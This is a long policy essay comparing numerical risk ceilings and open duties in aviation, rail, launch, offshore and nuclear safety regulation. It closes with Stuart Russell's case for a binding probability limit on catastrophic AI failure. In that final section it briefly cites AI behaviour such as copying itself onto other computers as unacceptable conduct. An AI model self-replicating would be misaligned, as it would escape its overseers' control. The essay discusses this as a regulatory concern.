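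The circular sets stricter limits for failures with worse effects. A "major" failure condition, which might injure passengers or significantly add to the crew's workload, may occur about once per 100,000 flight hours. A "hazardous" one, which could kill a small number of people, may occur about once per 10 million flight hours. A "catastrophic" one, which would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft, may occur about once per billion flight hours. An applicant who classifies a failure one level too low therefore has to meet a standard a hundred times weaker, however careful its later calculations are.

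The FAA allows some imprecision, so a calculated probability up to three times the limit can still count as "on the order of" one in a billion. But a design that meets the limit can still be rejected, for example if experience shows that the failure condition does occur. The regulation also forbids any design in which a single failure leads to catastrophe. Engineers have to assume that any one part will fail on any given flight, however reliable they think it is. This protects passengers against bad estimates, because a valve whose failure could be catastrophic must have a backup even if engineers have underestimated its chance of failure by a factor of a thousand.

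The FAA exempts some aircraft equipment from the probability requirement where it cannot get a credible number. It found that evacuations vary too much for anyone to calculate a probability for certain cabin safety equipment, so it requires particular design features or reliability tests instead. It treats jammed flight controls separately for a similar reason.

### The 2024 rule and hidden failures

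The current wording dates from the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule that took effect on 26 September 2024. It put definitions of the severity classes and probability terms into the regulation. The manufacturers Bombardier and Garmin wanted the definitions in guidance, where the FAA could change them more easily, but the agency refused. The rule also made the safety criteria more consistent across aircraft systems and made certain maintenance checks mandatory.

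Its main purpose was to deal with latent failures, which nobody notices when they happen. A backup pump, for instance, could be broken for months before the main pump fails and the crew needs it. The FAA acknowledged that its old regulations did not prevent it from certifying an aircraft with a hidden failure that could cause a catastrophe in combination with one other failure. Applicants now have to show three things about any such pair:

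- Adding further protection is impractical.
- Once the hidden failure is present, the remaining probability of catastrophe is "remote", which the guidance puts at about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour or less.
- The probabilities of the hidden failures that could combine with a given active failure add up to no more than 1 in 1,000.

The limit of 1 in 1,000 is written into the regulation itself and is binding. To see why it is useful, suppose a backup has a 1 in 10 chance of being broken without anyone knowing, and the main system fails once in 100 million hours. The combined probability is one in a billion per hour, so the design meets the overall figure. But on one flight in ten, the passengers would be a single failure away from disaster, so the new limit rules the design out.

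The FAA had proposed a 1 in 1,000 limit on the probability of all significant latent failures, except where this was impractical. Garmin objected that the limit would burden applicants even where several more things would have to go wrong before an accident. The FAA moved the general limit into its guidance and kept a binding limit only for pairs of failures.

The rule applies to applicants for new certificates. It does not require airlines to redesign the aircraft they already fly.

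### Binding numbers for trains, rockets and oil platforms

Other regulators have put their main numbers into binding texts, with quite different effects. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1136* (2015) defines a "highly improbable" failure on the railways as one that happens at most once in a billion operating hours. If the failure of a technical function could directly cause an accident that kills several people, the manufacturer does not have to reduce the risk further once it has shown that the failure is highly improbable. For accidents that typically affect very few people but kill at least one, the figure is once in 10 million operating hours.

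The regulation calls these numbers "harmonised design targets", and they are the strictest targets a country can normally demand before it recognises equipment approved elsewhere in the EU. Without this limit, a national authority could keep out foreign signalling equipment by demanding a stricter target. A country can still set a stricter target through a formally notified national rule if it needs to maintain its existing level of safety. Manufacturers can avoid the calculation by following an accepted code of practice or by comparing their system with a proven one.

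The railway limits do not apply to purely mechanical equipment, and meeting them is not enough for electronics and software. A software fault recurs whenever the same conditions do, whereas a worn-out part fails at random. The European Commission calls the software kind a systematic failure and requires manufacturers to control it through quality and safety processes as well as meet the limit. Dangerous behaviour by an AI model would mostly be systematic in this sense, because it would result from how developers built and trained the model.

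The US rule for rocket launches sets legal ceilings in the strict sense. *§ 450.101 Safety criteria*, published in the eCFR, the government's online text of federal regulations, allows an operator to begin a flight only if the risks to the public are within set limits. The main limit is on expected casualties, which analysts calculate by multiplying the probability of each possible accident by the number of people it would kill or seriously injure, then adding up the results. The total for the general public must not exceed 1 in 10,000 per launch. For example, a launch is exactly at the limit if its only possible accident has a 1 in 100 chance of happening and would kill or seriously injure 0.01 people on average. The risk to any one member of the public must also not exceed 1 in a million per launch.

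A low expected number of casualties can still include a small chance of disaster. For example, a 1 in 10 million chance of hurting 1,000 people works out at 0.0001 expected casualties. The rule therefore requires separate protection against events with severe consequences. Operators can provide it by showing that any reasonably foreseeable failure, however unlikely, would hurt no more than 0.001 people on average if it happened. They can instead use a system that aborts a flight when it goes wrong, or demonstrate that the vehicle is sufficiently reliable.

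The ceilings apply per launch, so the yearly risk can grow with the number of launches. A thousand launches a year, all at the limit, would mean an average of one casualty every ten years. The rule does require operators to re-estimate the risk. After each flight, they must compare the data with their earlier assumptions and resolve any inconsistency before the vehicle flies again.

The FAA (2026) announced in March that all US launch licensing now takes place under this rule. The industry wants looser limits. In its *Launch and Reentry License Requirements Improvement Aerospace Rulemaking Committee Recommendation Report* (2026), the FAA Aerospace Rulemaking Committee, a group of industry and government representatives, asks the agency to keep reviewing the ceilings and to consider raising them. The committee says that the ceilings reflect limits federal launch sites adopted more than 15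 years ago, and that the FAA has since made operators count more of the risk to ships without raising the total. Launch companies would clearly benefit from higher ceilings, but they have a point about the ships, because counting more of one risk under a fixed total leaves less room for the others.

The FAA Aerospace Rulemaking Committee also objects to the 0.001 test for spacecraft returning from orbit, which often cannot avoid flying over populated land. It says their operators routinely ask for waivers or for approval of an alternative. The FAA suggested replacing the fixed limits with a yearly risk budget for the whole industry and a limit for each mission that depends on the vehicle's capability. This would address the growth in total risk, but the committee's members could not agree on the proposal.

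*§ 11 Loads, load effects and resistance*, a rule from Norway's offshore safety regulator, Havtil, requires designers to ensure that no accident or environmental force with a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000 or more disables a main safety function, such as keeping an escape route open. The number determines which explosions and storms a platform must withstand. Like the old Dutch standard for water levels, it does not cap the probability that the structure itself will fail.

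| Rule | What the number applies to | Number | Legal status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US airliners | Each catastrophic failure condition | 1 in 1 billion per flight hour | Guidance on a binding phrase |
| US airliners | Sum of hidden failures that could combine with one active failure to cause a catastrophe | 1 in 1,000 | Binding |
| EU railways | Failure that could directly cause an accident with multiple deaths | 1 in 1 billion per operating hour | Design target in a binding regulation |
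| EU railways | Failure that could directly cause an accident with at least one death but few people affected | 1 in 10 million per operating hour | Design target in a binding regulation |
| US launches | Expected casualties among the general public | 1 in 10,000 per launch | Binding ceiling |
| US launches | Risk of death or serious injury to one member of the public | 1 in 1 million per launch | Binding ceiling |
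| Norwegian offshore platforms | Loads that must not disable a main safety function | 1 in 10,000 per year or more likely | Binding design requirement |

### Airworthiness directives

A single type certificate, the approval of an aircraft design, can cover thousands of aircraft. Under US regulations, the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive after approval if it finds an unsafe condition in a product and considers it likely to exist or develop in others of the same design. A directive can require inspections, new parts, flight restrictions or changes to the flight manual, usually by a deadline. Flying an affected aircraft without complying is illegal, although owners can ask the FAA to approve another way of fixing the problem.

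The FAA normally publishes a proposed directive and invites comments. In an emergency it can skip this step and send the directive straight to operators. A directive requires operators to upgrade even aircraft that met every requirement when the FAA approved them. It can take effect within days, whereas Dutch dike managers have until 2050 to complete their upgrades. The legal test for issuing a directive is whether the FAA judges that there is an "unsafe condition", and no regulation sets a failure probability above which it must ground a fleet.

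### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A flight-control function called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from one sensor. Nine days later, the FAA issued an emergency directive telling airlines to add instructions to the flight manual on how to recognise the problem and switch off the automatic controls responsible, but it did not require any change to MCAS.

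In early December, FAA staff predicted about 15 fatal crashes over the lifetime of some 4,800 aircraft if Boeing did not correct the design, or roughly one every two or three years. They reached this figure even after assuming that 99 out of 100 crews would handle the malfunction correctly. If each aircraft flew 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, 15 crashes would amount to about 35 per billion flight hours, far above the guideline of one per billion. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

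On 10 March 2019, MCAS malfunctioned on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and the crash killed all 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days later, after many other countries had done so.

At the rate the FAA had predicted, the chance of another crash in those four months was about 1 percent, because fewer than 400 of the aircraft were in service. The estimate was probably much too low, though the second crash could have been bad luck. False sensor readings are known to have set off MCAS on three flights. One crew, flying the same Lion Air aircraft the day before it crashed, switched off the automatic controls and landed safely. The other two crews lost control. Three flights are a small sample, but two failures in three would be very unlikely at a 99 percent success rate.

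The US National Transportation Safety Board examined Boeing's original assumptions in September 2019. Boeing had classed unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major" because it expected pilots to recognise the malfunction and respond quickly with an existing procedure. It based this rating partly on simulator tests that did not reproduce the many alarms a faulty sensor would set off at the same time. Because of the rating, neither the one-in-a-billion figure nor the principle that a single failure must not cause a catastrophe applied. If Boeing had rated the failure "catastrophic", it could not have justified relying on one sensor.

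As US law allows, the FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. An international panel of aviation regulators reported in October 2019 that the agency had not known enough about how MCAS worked, partly because information about it was scattered across documents. The panel also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who did the checking. A year later, after an investigation, the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives blamed both Boeing's technical assumptions and weak oversight by the FAA.

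The grounding lasted 20 months. In November 2020 the FAA issued a directive that finally required design changes, including software that compares two sensors before MCAS can act. Congress passed a law on aircraft certification the following month, and the FAA revised its guidance on safety assessments partly in response. Under the revised guidance, applicants who rely on pilots to prevent an accident should account for how long the pilots need to respond, and should not assume exceptional skill.

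## A number as guidance: nuclear safety in Britain and the United States

British and American nuclear regulators calculate accident probabilities in detail, but neither country's law sets a maximum probability for a reactor accident. The law states a standard in words, and the regulator uses numbers to help judge whether a plant meets it. The FAA's one-in-a-billion figure is also guidance, but aircraft makers normally have to meet it before approval, whereas nuclear regulators apply their numbers less strictly.

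### The argument for an open duty

Suppose the law allows a reactor one serious accident in 100,000 years, and the operator estimates one in 200,000. An engineer then finds that a £50,000 valve would halve the risk. Under this ceiling, the operator already complies and can leave the valve out. If the law instead requires every reasonable precaution, the operator has to fit it.

An open duty also gets stricter without new legislation, because operators have to adopt protective measures as they become cheaper. A ceiling stays the same until somebody changes it, and a government that wants to keep its existing plants running has to pick a number they can meet, which will probably be too lax for new ones. Stopping at the limit is also risky when the estimate is uncertain. If an operator calculates a risk of exactly 1 in 100,000 and the calculation is ten times too optimistic, the true risk is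 1 in 10,000, and a binding limit gives operators a reason to make optimistic estimates.

British nuclear operators justify the safety of their plants with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) date its formal introduction in the industry to 1965. They explain that safety cases belong to regulation that sets goals and leaves room for arguments specific to each system, so they object to a proposal to turn safety-case arguments for frontier AI into fixed standards. They also warn of "paper safety", where the safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that merely confirms what the company wanted to do. An open duty is especially vulnerable to this, because a company can produce a persuasive document instead of improving safety.

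A law can set a ceiling on risk and also require people to reduce the risk further where they reasonably can. British radiation law limits a worker's dose to 20 millisieverts a year and also requires employers to keep doses as far below that as is reasonably practicable. The valve example is therefore an argument against relying on a ceiling alone. Anyone who wants to keep numbers out of statute altogether would also have to show that a legal limit weakens the duty to do better, for instance because inspectors and managers start to treat the limit as the goal.

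### The reasonably practicable test

The Court of Appeal gave Britain's open duty its modern form in 1949, in *Edwards v National Coal Board*. A miner had died when an unsupported section of an underground road collapsed. According to CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), the Coal Mines Act 1911 gave mine owners an absolute duty to make the roof and sides of such roads secure. An owner could escape liability only by proving that this was not reasonably practicable.

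The Coal Board argued that it could not afford to shore up every road in its mines. The court replied that only some roads needed support, and that the Board had not weighed the cost of supporting them against the danger. Lord Justice Asquith described the test as a computation in which the owner weighs the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. The owner is excused only if there is a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice.

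Parliament later put the phrase into the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which covers nearly every British workplace, including nuclear plants. Under the Act, the employer still has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

In an invented example of how the computation might work today, a plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill 100 people. A new safety system would cut this to 1 in 100,000, which prevents an average of 0.009 deaths per year. If the authorities value each death prevented at £2 million, the benefit is £18,000 a year, or £540,000 over 30 years, leaving aside discounting and property damage. The operator can reject the system only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, so the operator multiplies the benefit by a factor before comparing the two. British regulators have suggested factors from about 2 for low risks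 to about 10 for high ones. With a factor of 10, the operator has to install the system if it costs less than £5.4 million.

If the plant will instead close in five years, the benefit falls to £90,000 and the most the operator has to spend falls to £900,000. The law then requires a £3 million system at the newer plant but not at the older one, even though the yearly danger to the neighbours is the same. A ceiling would hold both plants to the same limit.

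### British bands and targets

The test does not say when a risk is so high that no saving could excuse it. In 1987 Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national safety regulator, publish its view of tolerable risk. HSE did so in 1988 and extended the scheme to other industries in 2001. It divides individual risk into three bands:

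| Band | Yearly risk of death | What the regulator expects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Reduce the risk or stop, except in extraordinary circumstances |
| Tolerable | Between those levels and 1 in 1 million | Reduce the risk until the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in 1 million | Usually nothing more, though the legal duty still applies |

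The Dutch limit on individual risk from floods, 1 in 100,000 per year, would fall in the middle of the British tolerable band. For societal risk, HSE regards an accident that kills 50 people or more as intolerable if its estimated probability exceeds 1 in 5,000 per year.

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses British nuclear sites, gives its inspectors a stricter set of numerical targets. Most targets have two levels: a Basic Safety Level that a new plant should at least meet, and a Basic Safety Objective below which inspectors normally stop pressing for improvement.

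| Yearly probability | Basic Safety Level | Basic Safety Objective |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An accident on the site kills a given person outside it | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| An accident on the site kills 100 people or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |

ONR's objective for 100 deaths matches the Dutch reference line for chemical plants, although ONR also counts deaths from cancer years later. The level that new British nuclear plants should at least meet is a hundred times looser.

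These accident targets are not legal limits. Under ONR's guidance to inspectors, an operator may sometimes stop before it reaches the objective, if going further would cost grossly more than it is worth. But an operator that has reached the objective must still do better if it reasonably can. The objective only limits how much time inspectors spend on a well-protected plant. In practice, this may have nearly the same effect as limiting the operator's legal duty, since an operator is unlikely to spend millions on an improvement that no inspector is asking for.

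### Complaints from Brussels and from the industry

The European Commission thought the British test was too lenient. A 1989 European directive required employers to ensure workers' safety in every aspect related to their work, with exceptions only for unusual or unforeseeable events. The Commission took Britain to the European Court of Justice, arguing that the words "so far as is reasonably practicable" excused employers in cases where the directive did not. The court dismissed the case in June 2007. It found that the directive did not require employers to be liable for every accident regardless of fault, and that the Commission had not shown how the British wording fell short of the directive.

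More recently, critics have complained that the test demands too much. In 2025 the British government set up a Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce under the economist John Fingleton. Its final report, published that November, blamed part of the high cost of British nuclear projects on fragmented and overly risk-averse regulation. It made 47 recommendations and called for clearer guidance on which risks are tolerable and how to keep safety spending in proportion to them. Within days, the government accepted the recommendations in principle and promised a plan to carry them out.

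The complaint is plausible. Nobody can look up the point at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate, so a company that fears a long delay may offer more protection than the law requires, and an inspector has little reason to object. With a published ceiling, the company would at least know when it had done enough, which is also why a ceiling is unattractive to people who want continual improvement.

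### The American safety goals

In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act requires "adequate protection" of public health and safety but does not define it. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the NRC spent several years discussing how safe reactors should be. In 1986 it adopted two numerical objectives in a policy statement:

- For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of death from all other accidents.
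- For the population within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

Americans then faced a yearly risk of accidental death of about 5 in 10,000, so the first objective was 5 in 10 million per year. The yearly risk of dying of cancer was about 2 in 1,000, so the second was 2 in 1 million. Both are close to the British objective of 1 in 1 million, but they are averages, so some residents may face a higher risk.

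Calculating cancer deaths requires assumptions about wind, evacuation and the amount of radiation that escapes. The NRC therefore uses a simpler benchmark, a probability of core damage of 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. In a pessimistic case, NRC staff calculated that a severe accident would give an average person within ten miles about a 4 in 1,000 chance of dying of cancer. Multiplying the two gives:

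1/10,000 × 4/1,000 = 4 in 10 million per year

This is a fifth of the level in the second objective, so a plant that meets the benchmark should meet the objective comfortably. If the roughly 95 American reactors were all exactly at the benchmark, there would still be core damage at one of them about once a century on average.

The objectives count only deaths. The Fukushima accident forced about 160,000 people to leave their homes, but it would barely count against the first objective because acute radiation killed nobody. A goal for catastrophic failure can therefore leave out most of the damage, depending on which harms it measures.

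Neither the goals nor the benchmark is a licence condition. The NRC wrote in 1986 that it wanted to use the goals to judge its regulations in general, and it considered the estimates too uncertain to decide individual licences. A plant normally provides adequate protection by complying with detailed rules on its design and operation. If the benchmark were binding, opponents could challenge the whole probability calculation at every licence hearing.

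The number still affects decisions. Under NRC guidance, an operator that wants to relax a requirement estimates how much the change would add to the annual probability of core damage. The NRC generally considers increases below 1 in 1 million. If the increase is between 1 in 1 million and 1 in 100,000, the plant's total probability of core damage should be below the benchmark of 1 in 10,000. The NRC does not normally consider larger increases.

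If a plant reaches the benchmark without asking for any change, the NRC may still let it run. In 2010 NRC staff estimated that earthquakes alone gave Indian Point 3, a reactor about 40 kilometres north of New York City, a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year. That was enough to reach the benchmark without counting the risk from fires, floods or broken pipes. The NRC judged the plant safe enough to keep running while the agency studied the problem, and the reactor ran until 2021.

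### The backfit rule

The NRC can order an existing plant to improve, but it has to justify the order under the backfit rule. eCFR's *§ 50.109 Backfitting* defines a backfit as a change to a plant's equipment, design, procedures or organisation that results from a new or reinterpreted NRC requirement. Before imposing one, the NRC normally has to take three steps:

1. It prepares a documented analysis, which covers matters such as the change in risk to the public, the exposure of workers, the cost of installation and the cost of shutting the plant during the work.
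2. It determines that the backfit would bring a substantial increase in overall protection.
3. It determines that this increase justifies the direct and indirect costs for the plant.

The rule sets no number for "substantial". The NRC does not have to do the analysis or meet either test in three cases: when the plant does not comply with its licence or existing rules, when the change is necessary for adequate protection, and when the NRC is defining or redefining what counts as adequate. If adequate protection requires a change, the NRC has to order it whatever the cost. If several methods would be enough, the operator can ordinarily choose the cheapest.

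The distinction between adequate protection and everything above it comes from a lawsuit in which the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, challenged the NRC's 1985 revision of the rule. In 1987 the federal appeals court in Washington struck down the revision because its wording could have let the NRC consider cost when deciding what adequate protection required. The court held that the Atomic Energy Act forbids this but allows the NRC to weigh costs when it requires more than adequate protection. The NRC reissued the rule in 1988 with the exceptions spelled out, and the same court upheld it in 1989.

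The result of the cost test depends heavily on the estimated failure probability. Suppose a $30 million pump would halve the probability of core damage at a plant, and an accident would cost $200 billion. If the probability is 1 in 20,000 per year, the pump saves an average of $5 million a year, or $100 million over 20 years before discounting, which easily justifies its cost. If the probability is 1 in 1 million, the pump saves an average of $100,000 a year, or $2 million in total, and the proposal fails. So an operator whose estimate is fifty times too low avoids having to make an upgrade that a correct estimate would have justified.

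The British and American tests both compare cost with safety, but they place the burden of proof on different parties. A British operator has to show that a further precaution would cost grossly more than it is worth. In the United States, the regulator has to show that the precaution would help substantially and is worth the money. So when the evidence is unclear, a British operator should have to take the precaution, but an American one can wait.

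### Fukushima and the recalculated hazards

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, which its owner had prepared for a wave of 5.7 metres. Three reactors melted down. The owner's engineers had calculated in 2008 that a wave could exceed 15 metres, but the company had not upgraded the plant in response.

That October, Britain's chief nuclear inspector, Mike Weightman, reported that he had found no fundamental weakness in the country's plants. He still made 38 recommendations, and the operator EDF spent about £200 million on improvements such as mobile emergency equipment and stronger flood defences. British licences already required operators to review their safety cases periodically, normally every ten years, and the reasonably practicable test applied to whatever the review found. In 2013 EDF shut both reactors at Dungeness B, on the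 Kent coast, for about two months to improve the sea defences, after new analysis showed that the defences offered less protection than EDF had thought. Supporters of an open duty would hope for this kind of response, although the memory of Fukushima probably helped.

The NRC responded in March 2012 by ordering every plant to obtain portable pumps, generators and other equipment that could keep the fuel cool if the installed systems failed. It treated the equipment as necessary for adequate protection, so it did not have to show that the benefits justified the cost. That month it also sent operators a request for information that required them to recalculate the flood and earthquake hazards at their sites with current methods and data.

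Many of the new figures were worse than those used to design the plants. In 2019, Bloomberg reporters reviewed the correspondence between the NRC and operators and found that 54 of the roughly 60 plants then operating had not been designed for the flood risk they now faced. Under the American rules, re-estimating a hazard and upgrading for it are separate duties, so the recalculation did not by itself oblige anyone to strengthen a plant. Japan, by contrast, applied its new safety standards to existing reactors.

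In December 2016, NRC staff proposed a final rule that would have made the 2012 orders on emergency equipment permanent and required operators to protect that equipment against the recalculated floods and earthquakes. Without that protection, a flood higher than the original design allowed for could disable the ordinary safety systems and the emergency pumps together.

On 24 January 2019 the commissioners voted 3 to 2 to remove that requirement. The majority, Kristine Svinicki, Annie Caputo and David Wright, reasoned that nobody had shown it was necessary for adequate protection at every plant or justified it under the backfit rule. They preferred to examine the new hazards site by site, and kept the NRC's power to order a backfit at any plant that needed one. Jeff Baran and Stephen Burns dissented, arguing that the decision abandoned a central lesson of Fukushima. Baran argued that plants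 would only have to prepare for hazards based on outdated estimates, often made decades earlier when scientists knew much less about floods and earthquakes.

The vote mainly changed who had to act. Under the staff's proposal, a worse hazard estimate would have obliged the operator to protect its emergency equipment, whereas the final rule requires the NRC to make the case for protection at each plant. The majority had a reasonable point that plants differ. A plant on a hill and a plant below a large dam need different protection, and a new flood estimate can exceed the old one by a few centimetres without any real danger. Many operators had also adapted their emergency plans to the new figures by the time of the vote. But the staff's proposal already let each operator choose protection suited to its site.

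The dispute also shows how much depends on the undefined words "adequate protection". The commissioners had the same hazard estimates and were applying the same statute. If three of them had judged that adequate protection required measures against the new hazards, cost would have been irrelevant. A numerical ceiling on core damage would still have required judgement, but the majority would have had to explain how each plant stayed below it with the new hazards included.

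### American rules in late 2026

In 2019 Congress asked the NRC to create a new licensing route for reactors. The result, Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. The older rules were written largely for big water-cooled reactors and do not fit many of the designs now in development, according to Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026). Applicants can still use the two older routes, but Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) describes Part 53 as less prescriptive.

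Part 53, a rule designed around risk assessment, could have given the United States a binding number. An early draft by NRC staff would have required applicants to meet the 1986 safety goals. In 2024 the commissioners told the staff to remove that requirement and let applicants propose their own measures of overall risk.

President Trump ordered a much broader revision in Executive Order 14300, signed on 23 May 2025. An NRC schedule from February 2026 set 23 November 2026, 18 months after the order, as the final date for some of the new rules. Many of the rules are late, and Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), updated on 1 September, shows most of the main reactor rules becoming final between January and March 2027.

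A few changes are complete or nearly so. In October the NRC finalised a rule that lets applicants rely on tests and analyses from reactor demonstrations run by the Department of Energy or the military, although the NRC still evaluates the commercial design itself. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) calls this the first major change to the agency's reactor regulations under the order. In November the agency announced a rule that confines its independent committee of reactor safety experts to novel designs and other matters important to safety (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). Narrowing the committee's role matters more in the United States than it would under the Dutch system, because an agency that relies on judgement more than on a fixed number needs people who can challenge that judgement.

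American radiation rules set maximum doses and also require operators to keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable", an open duty close to the British test. The executive order told the NRC to reconsider this duty, along with the assumption that even the smallest dose of radiation adds some risk of cancer, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). In July the agency also proposed to drop the duty and keep the existing dose limits, Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026) reports. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, argues that nobody can be sure what "reasonable" means. ABC News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (2026) notes that the duty has kept exposure down for 50 years and that countries around the world have adopted it.

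The proposal covers routine radiation doses and would not limit the probability of accidents, but adopting it would still test the argument about the £50,000 valve. If operators let doses rise towards the legal maximum once the open duty has gone, the duty was keeping them down. If doses stay where they are, other pressures, such as insurance, reputation or professional habit, were probably keeping them low.

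The backfit rule may change too. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) describes a broad proposal, published in September, that would revise how the NRC imposes new requirements on existing plants. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance lists 31 March 2027 as the date for the final version. Until then, an operator who learns that an American plant's flood hazard is worse than its designers believed can lawfully keep operating it unchanged, unless the NRC shows that an upgrade passes the backfit test or falls under one of the exceptions.

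## The case for a numerical ceiling on catastrophic AI failure

People who want a numerical ceiling for AI would let a company release a model only after it showed that the probability of a catastrophe was below a set number. This would put the burden of proof on the company, whereas the NRC usually has to show that an upgrade at an existing reactor is worth the cost before ordering it. Their main argument is that regulators should be consistent. Regulators already apply such numbers to airliners and rocket launches, whose accidents can kill hundreds of people. Some of the people building frontier AI say it could kill everyone, but no government has set a limit on the probability of that.

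### The developer's burden

The best-known supporter of this view is Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), which he submitted to a US Senate forum, he argues that developers should have to demonstrate rigorously to regulators that their systems are safe before releasing them. Governments already require this for nuclear power, aviation and medicines.

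Russell gave no number at that point. He conceded that "safe" was too vague a requirement and proposed starting with obviously unacceptable behaviour, such as a system copying itself onto other computers, revealing classified information or defaming real people. A system that did any of these things would have to come off the market. Developers of open-source models would have to build in a way for regulators to shut down every copy. Russell called such rules necessary but not sufficient, and expected them to push companies into research on making AI predictable.

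In an interview on Solar Daily, Stuart Russell says governments should require either mathematical proof or statistical evidence that outsiders can inspect. The statistical option requires a maximum failure rate, because a sample of results can only show that failures are rarer than some chosen rate. NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World* quotes his appeal to governments to set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence. Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), a summary of a question-and-answer session he gave in January, gives an example: an AI that impersonates a human once a month might be tolerable, but the limit for extinction should be perhaps 1 in 100 million per year. The FAA similarly sets stricter limits for more serious classes of aircraft failure.

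Russell wants a law because he thinks companies cannot slow down alone. Fortune (2026) reports that he believes the heads of the main AI companies would all like to stop racing, but that a company that stopped would lose its place to competitors and its investors would remove the chief executive. *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (Whitworth, 2025) quotes Russell as saying that one chief executive told him only government could end the race. Nobody else can check these private conversations, but they are consistent with a later public statement by one company head. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for companies and countries to cooperate on pacing AI development. A ceiling that applied to every developer would remove much of the penalty for slowing down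 first, at least within the countries that adopted it.

### From a meltdown to extinction

Russell derives his number from a risk that people already tolerate. In the interview with Whitworth, he supposes that an acceptable probability of a nuclear meltdown is 1 in 10 million per year. Extinction would be far worse, so he concludes that its acceptable probability must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion.

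He also compared AI with natural hazards in pre-trial testimony on 2 December 2025, in the legal fight between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes him as saying that the risk from AI should be no worse than the background risk from asteroids and similar hazards, and that humanity would accept something close to 1 in 100 million per year. The asteroid that wiped out most of the dinosaurs struck about 66 million years ago, so his figure is roughly the right order of magnitude for the asteroid risk. But nobody chose that risk, and a ceiling at the same level would let AI companies double the natural risk.

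The nuclear comparison is shakier, because Russell's starting figure varies. According to Koch in *Germansplaining*, he used 1 in a million per year at a conference in Munich. Official figures vary too. Britain's objective for a nuclear accident that kills 100 people or more is 1 in 10 million per year, while the American benchmark for core damage is 1 in 10,000 per reactor. If Russell had started from the American benchmark and made extinction 10 to 100 times rarer, as he did with Whitworth, his ceiling would have been between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. The size of that step is a judgement that he does not derive from any existing rule.

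Russell then compares the ceiling with AI executives' estimates. Whitworth lists 25 percent from Amodei, 20 percent from Musk and 10 percent from Sundar Pichai of Google. Russell told Whitworth that AI systems are therefore 100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow, but in Munich he put the factor at 10 million. The figures probably differ because the ceiling is per year, while the executives' estimates don't specify a period. Dividing 10 percent by 1 in 100 million gives 10 million. If the 10 percent is first spread over a century, it becomes 1 in 1,000 per year, which is 100,000 times the looser end of his range and a million times the stricter end.

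Franzen also reports an estimate that does cover a set period. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. That is about 1 percent per year, or a million times a ceiling of 1 in 100 million. Hubinger's estimate is also a better match because it is for extinction, while Amodei's 25 percent was for catastrophic harm to humanity, which could fall well short of that.

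All of these figures are informed guesses. When a lawyer asked Russell whether the risk could be expressed as a percentage in any scientifically reliable way, he said this was very difficult, partly because nobody understands how the systems work. He could not say where the widely quoted estimates came from. An opponent could fairly object that guesses cannot prove AI is a million times too dangerous.

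Russell's argument does not need that claim, however. Even if Hubinger's estimate is 10,000 times too high, the true figure is about 1 in a million per year, still a hundred times the ceiling. And if the developer has the burden of proof, the lack of a reliable estimate is a reason to withhold approval, just as an estimate above the ceiling would be.

### Developers who cannot comply

According to Russell, AI companies say that they do not know how to comply with any requirement on risk, so governments should not impose one. Stellar Moments reports his answer that this argument would be poorly received if it came from the makers of nuclear power stations, medicines, buildings or aeroplanes. He imagines an aviation industry that breeds giant birds to carry passengers. When the regulator asks for safety standards, the breeders say that they can't guarantee anything because they don't know how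 the birds work, and that the birds keep eating people or dropping them in the sea.

This is a good answer to who should bear the consequences when the probability is unknown, but it is less accurate about how regulators treat a missing number. For some cabin safety equipment, the FAA replaced the probability requirement with things manufacturers could prove. An AI regulator could do the same, and Russell's 2023 list of unacceptable behaviour was a step in that direction.

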